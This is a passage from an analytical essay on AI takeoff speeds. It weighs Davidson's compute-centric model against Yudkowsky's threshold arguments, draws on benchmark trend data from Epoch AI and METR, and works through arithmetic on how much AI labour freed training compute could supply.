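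An increase of 80 percentage points spread evenly over three years is a little over 2 points a month. A developer that releases a model every two months would go from one that can do 60% of tasks to one that can do 64% or 65%. The old model could already contribute to all of the tasks the new one can do, except those in the added 4 or 5 points.

Davidson emphasizes that continuous progress can still be very fast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter account of the research, he gives about a 15% chance that the transition takes less than a year even without any sudden breaks in progress. But a surge within weeks would be much faster, and his overall estimates in 2023 gave only about a 3% chance that the whole transition would take five weeks or less.

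The simulation counts a task as automatable only once there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone doing it. Davidson found that a lack of computing power for this rarely held automation back. If so, the timing of the transition depends mostly on what models can do, and freeing more machines to run them would not change the timing much.

Copies that take little compute to run even make progress smoother, because a developer can use them to get more out of a weaker model. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He suggests that running a weaker AI in vast numbers could cut the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The overhang exists because training a model takes far more compute than running it, and that same gap would then let developers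 start the work earlier, with a worse model.

### The case for thresholds

Yudkowsky (2021), a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that steady progress in a technology doesn't guarantee steady progress in its effects. For example, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows if each leads to 1.001. Similarly, the Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not simply aircraft that flew 80% slower. On this view, an AI model's predecessor may share nearly all of its design and still be able to do almost none of the same work.

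This could happen with ordinary models on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time completes 1.7% of such tasks. Halving the error rate to 2% raises the completion rate to 13%, a second halving raises it to 37%, and a third raises it to 61%. These halvings multiply the number of finished tasks by about eight, then by less than three, then by about 1.7. The first halving gives the largest multiple because the old model finished almost no tasks, but it adds the fewest finished tasks.

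During the debate, Christiano proposed measuring progress by how much computing a task takes. He thought almost any task could be done at first with a lot of computing and later with less. On this view, w_old is above zero. The 1.7% model needs about 60 attempts to finish a task and its successor needs seven or eight, so the older model can do the same work with about eight times as much computing. That only helps if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which is possible for a program that can be tested but may not be for a business plan.

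Yudkowsky also argued that regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from having much effect, so the first large effects would come from something much stronger. Christiano partly agreed. He thought a very sudden takeoff was likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day that changed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave sudden change in general about a one-in-three chance. AI Impacts was more skeptical, finding no convincing argument that large discontinuities are more likely in AI than in other technologies, where they are extremely rare.

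### How large the steps have been

Progress between successive models since 2024 looks fairly continuous on broad tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. A rise of 14 points a year works out to less than 2 points per change of leader.

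The steps that matter for a company's fleet are those between its own models, and these can be larger. Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points, or seven months of progress at the usual rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off improvement and made progress two to three times as fast on three of the four measures it examined. Another jump may have come in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia, a display of Epoch AI's scores, lists at 174. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score of 137 in September 2024 gives about 167, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of the trend. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds models, which can shift scores by a few points.

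A gain of a few points on an index can come with a large change in useful work. In METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model, GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 was better value than people at small budgets. On that job w_old was close to zero, even though the models are only seven months apart on the index. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's point about individual tasks, but it doesn't show that a model can cross the threshold on most tasks at once.

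METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is closer to real work. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports tenfold annual growth, well above METR's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold. At that rate, seven weeks of progress lengthens the horizon by 36%.

The gain from one model to the next is hard to measure this way. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how far this exceeded its author's forecast. But *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the test couldn't clearly separate GPT-4 from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a plainly better model released 15 months later. A test that noisy can't show whether Opus 4.6 was a few months or a year ahead of the trend.

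OpenAI's records of its own agents give a rough estimate of w_new / w_old. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate doubled on tasks that take people two to four hours and rose 2.7-fold on tasks that take four to eight hours. If the improvement came in equal steps every seven weeks, the ratio was about 1.17 to 1.26 per step. If a single release caused all of it, the ratio was 2 to 2.7. These estimates assume that an attempt took as much computing in October as in March. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated.

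Combining the gains from a better model with the factor of 1.04 to 1.11 from the machines released by a typical Claude run gives a total jump in AI labor by a factor of 1.2 to 3. The released machines account for about 40% of the added labor if the run was large and the model only slightly better, and about 6% if the run was small and the model much better.

### Mistakes that change the answer

The number of AGI copies that a freed training cluster could run at once depends on how long training took, and people easily mistake the total running time for this number. Davidson's central guess of 10^36 FLOP for training AGI is enough to run one copy, at 10^16 FLOP/s, for about 3 trillion years. A cluster that finished training in 100 days could run about 12 trillion copies at once, close to the 10 trillion that Davidson gives, while one that took ten years could run only about 300 billion.

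People also mistake a run's share of a year's compute for the share of machines it frees. GPT-4.5's run used 7% of the year's compute but freed 22% of the machines, so using the first figure gives a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.6 and understates the jump.

Counting tokens as finished work usually makes the jump look larger. Davidson's 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, used a toy example of a training cluster that could run an AGI for 40 million forward passes a second, each producing about one token. Epoch AI estimates that people think at around eight tokens a second, so the cluster seems to match 5 million people. But Davidson noted that an early AGI might need 1,000 passes to match one second of human work, in which case the cluster would match only 40,000 people.

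The formula avoids part of this problem if the old and new models use the same number of tokens per task, because the conversion from tokens to work then cancels. If the new model uses three times as many tokens per task, a fleet that grows by 40% finishes fewer than half as many tasks as before, unless the extra tokens also raise the model's success rate.
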